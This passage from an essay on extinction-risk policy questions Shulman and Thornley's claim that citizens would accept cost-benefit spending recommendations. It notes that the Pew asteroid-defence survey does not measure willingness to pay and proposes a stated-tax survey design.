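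Low spending is a bigger problem for Shulman and Thornley's claim that citizens would accept what the sum recommends. If voters understood the risk and still refused a $10 tax for a reduction in risk worth $20 to each of them by the sum, then the sum would not measure what they were willing to pay. The Pew survey doesn't show whether voters would pay, because people could call asteroid defence a priority without paying for it. Researchers could get better evidence by asking people whether they would pay a stated tax for a stated reduction in the risk of extinction, and telling them what other countries would contribute.
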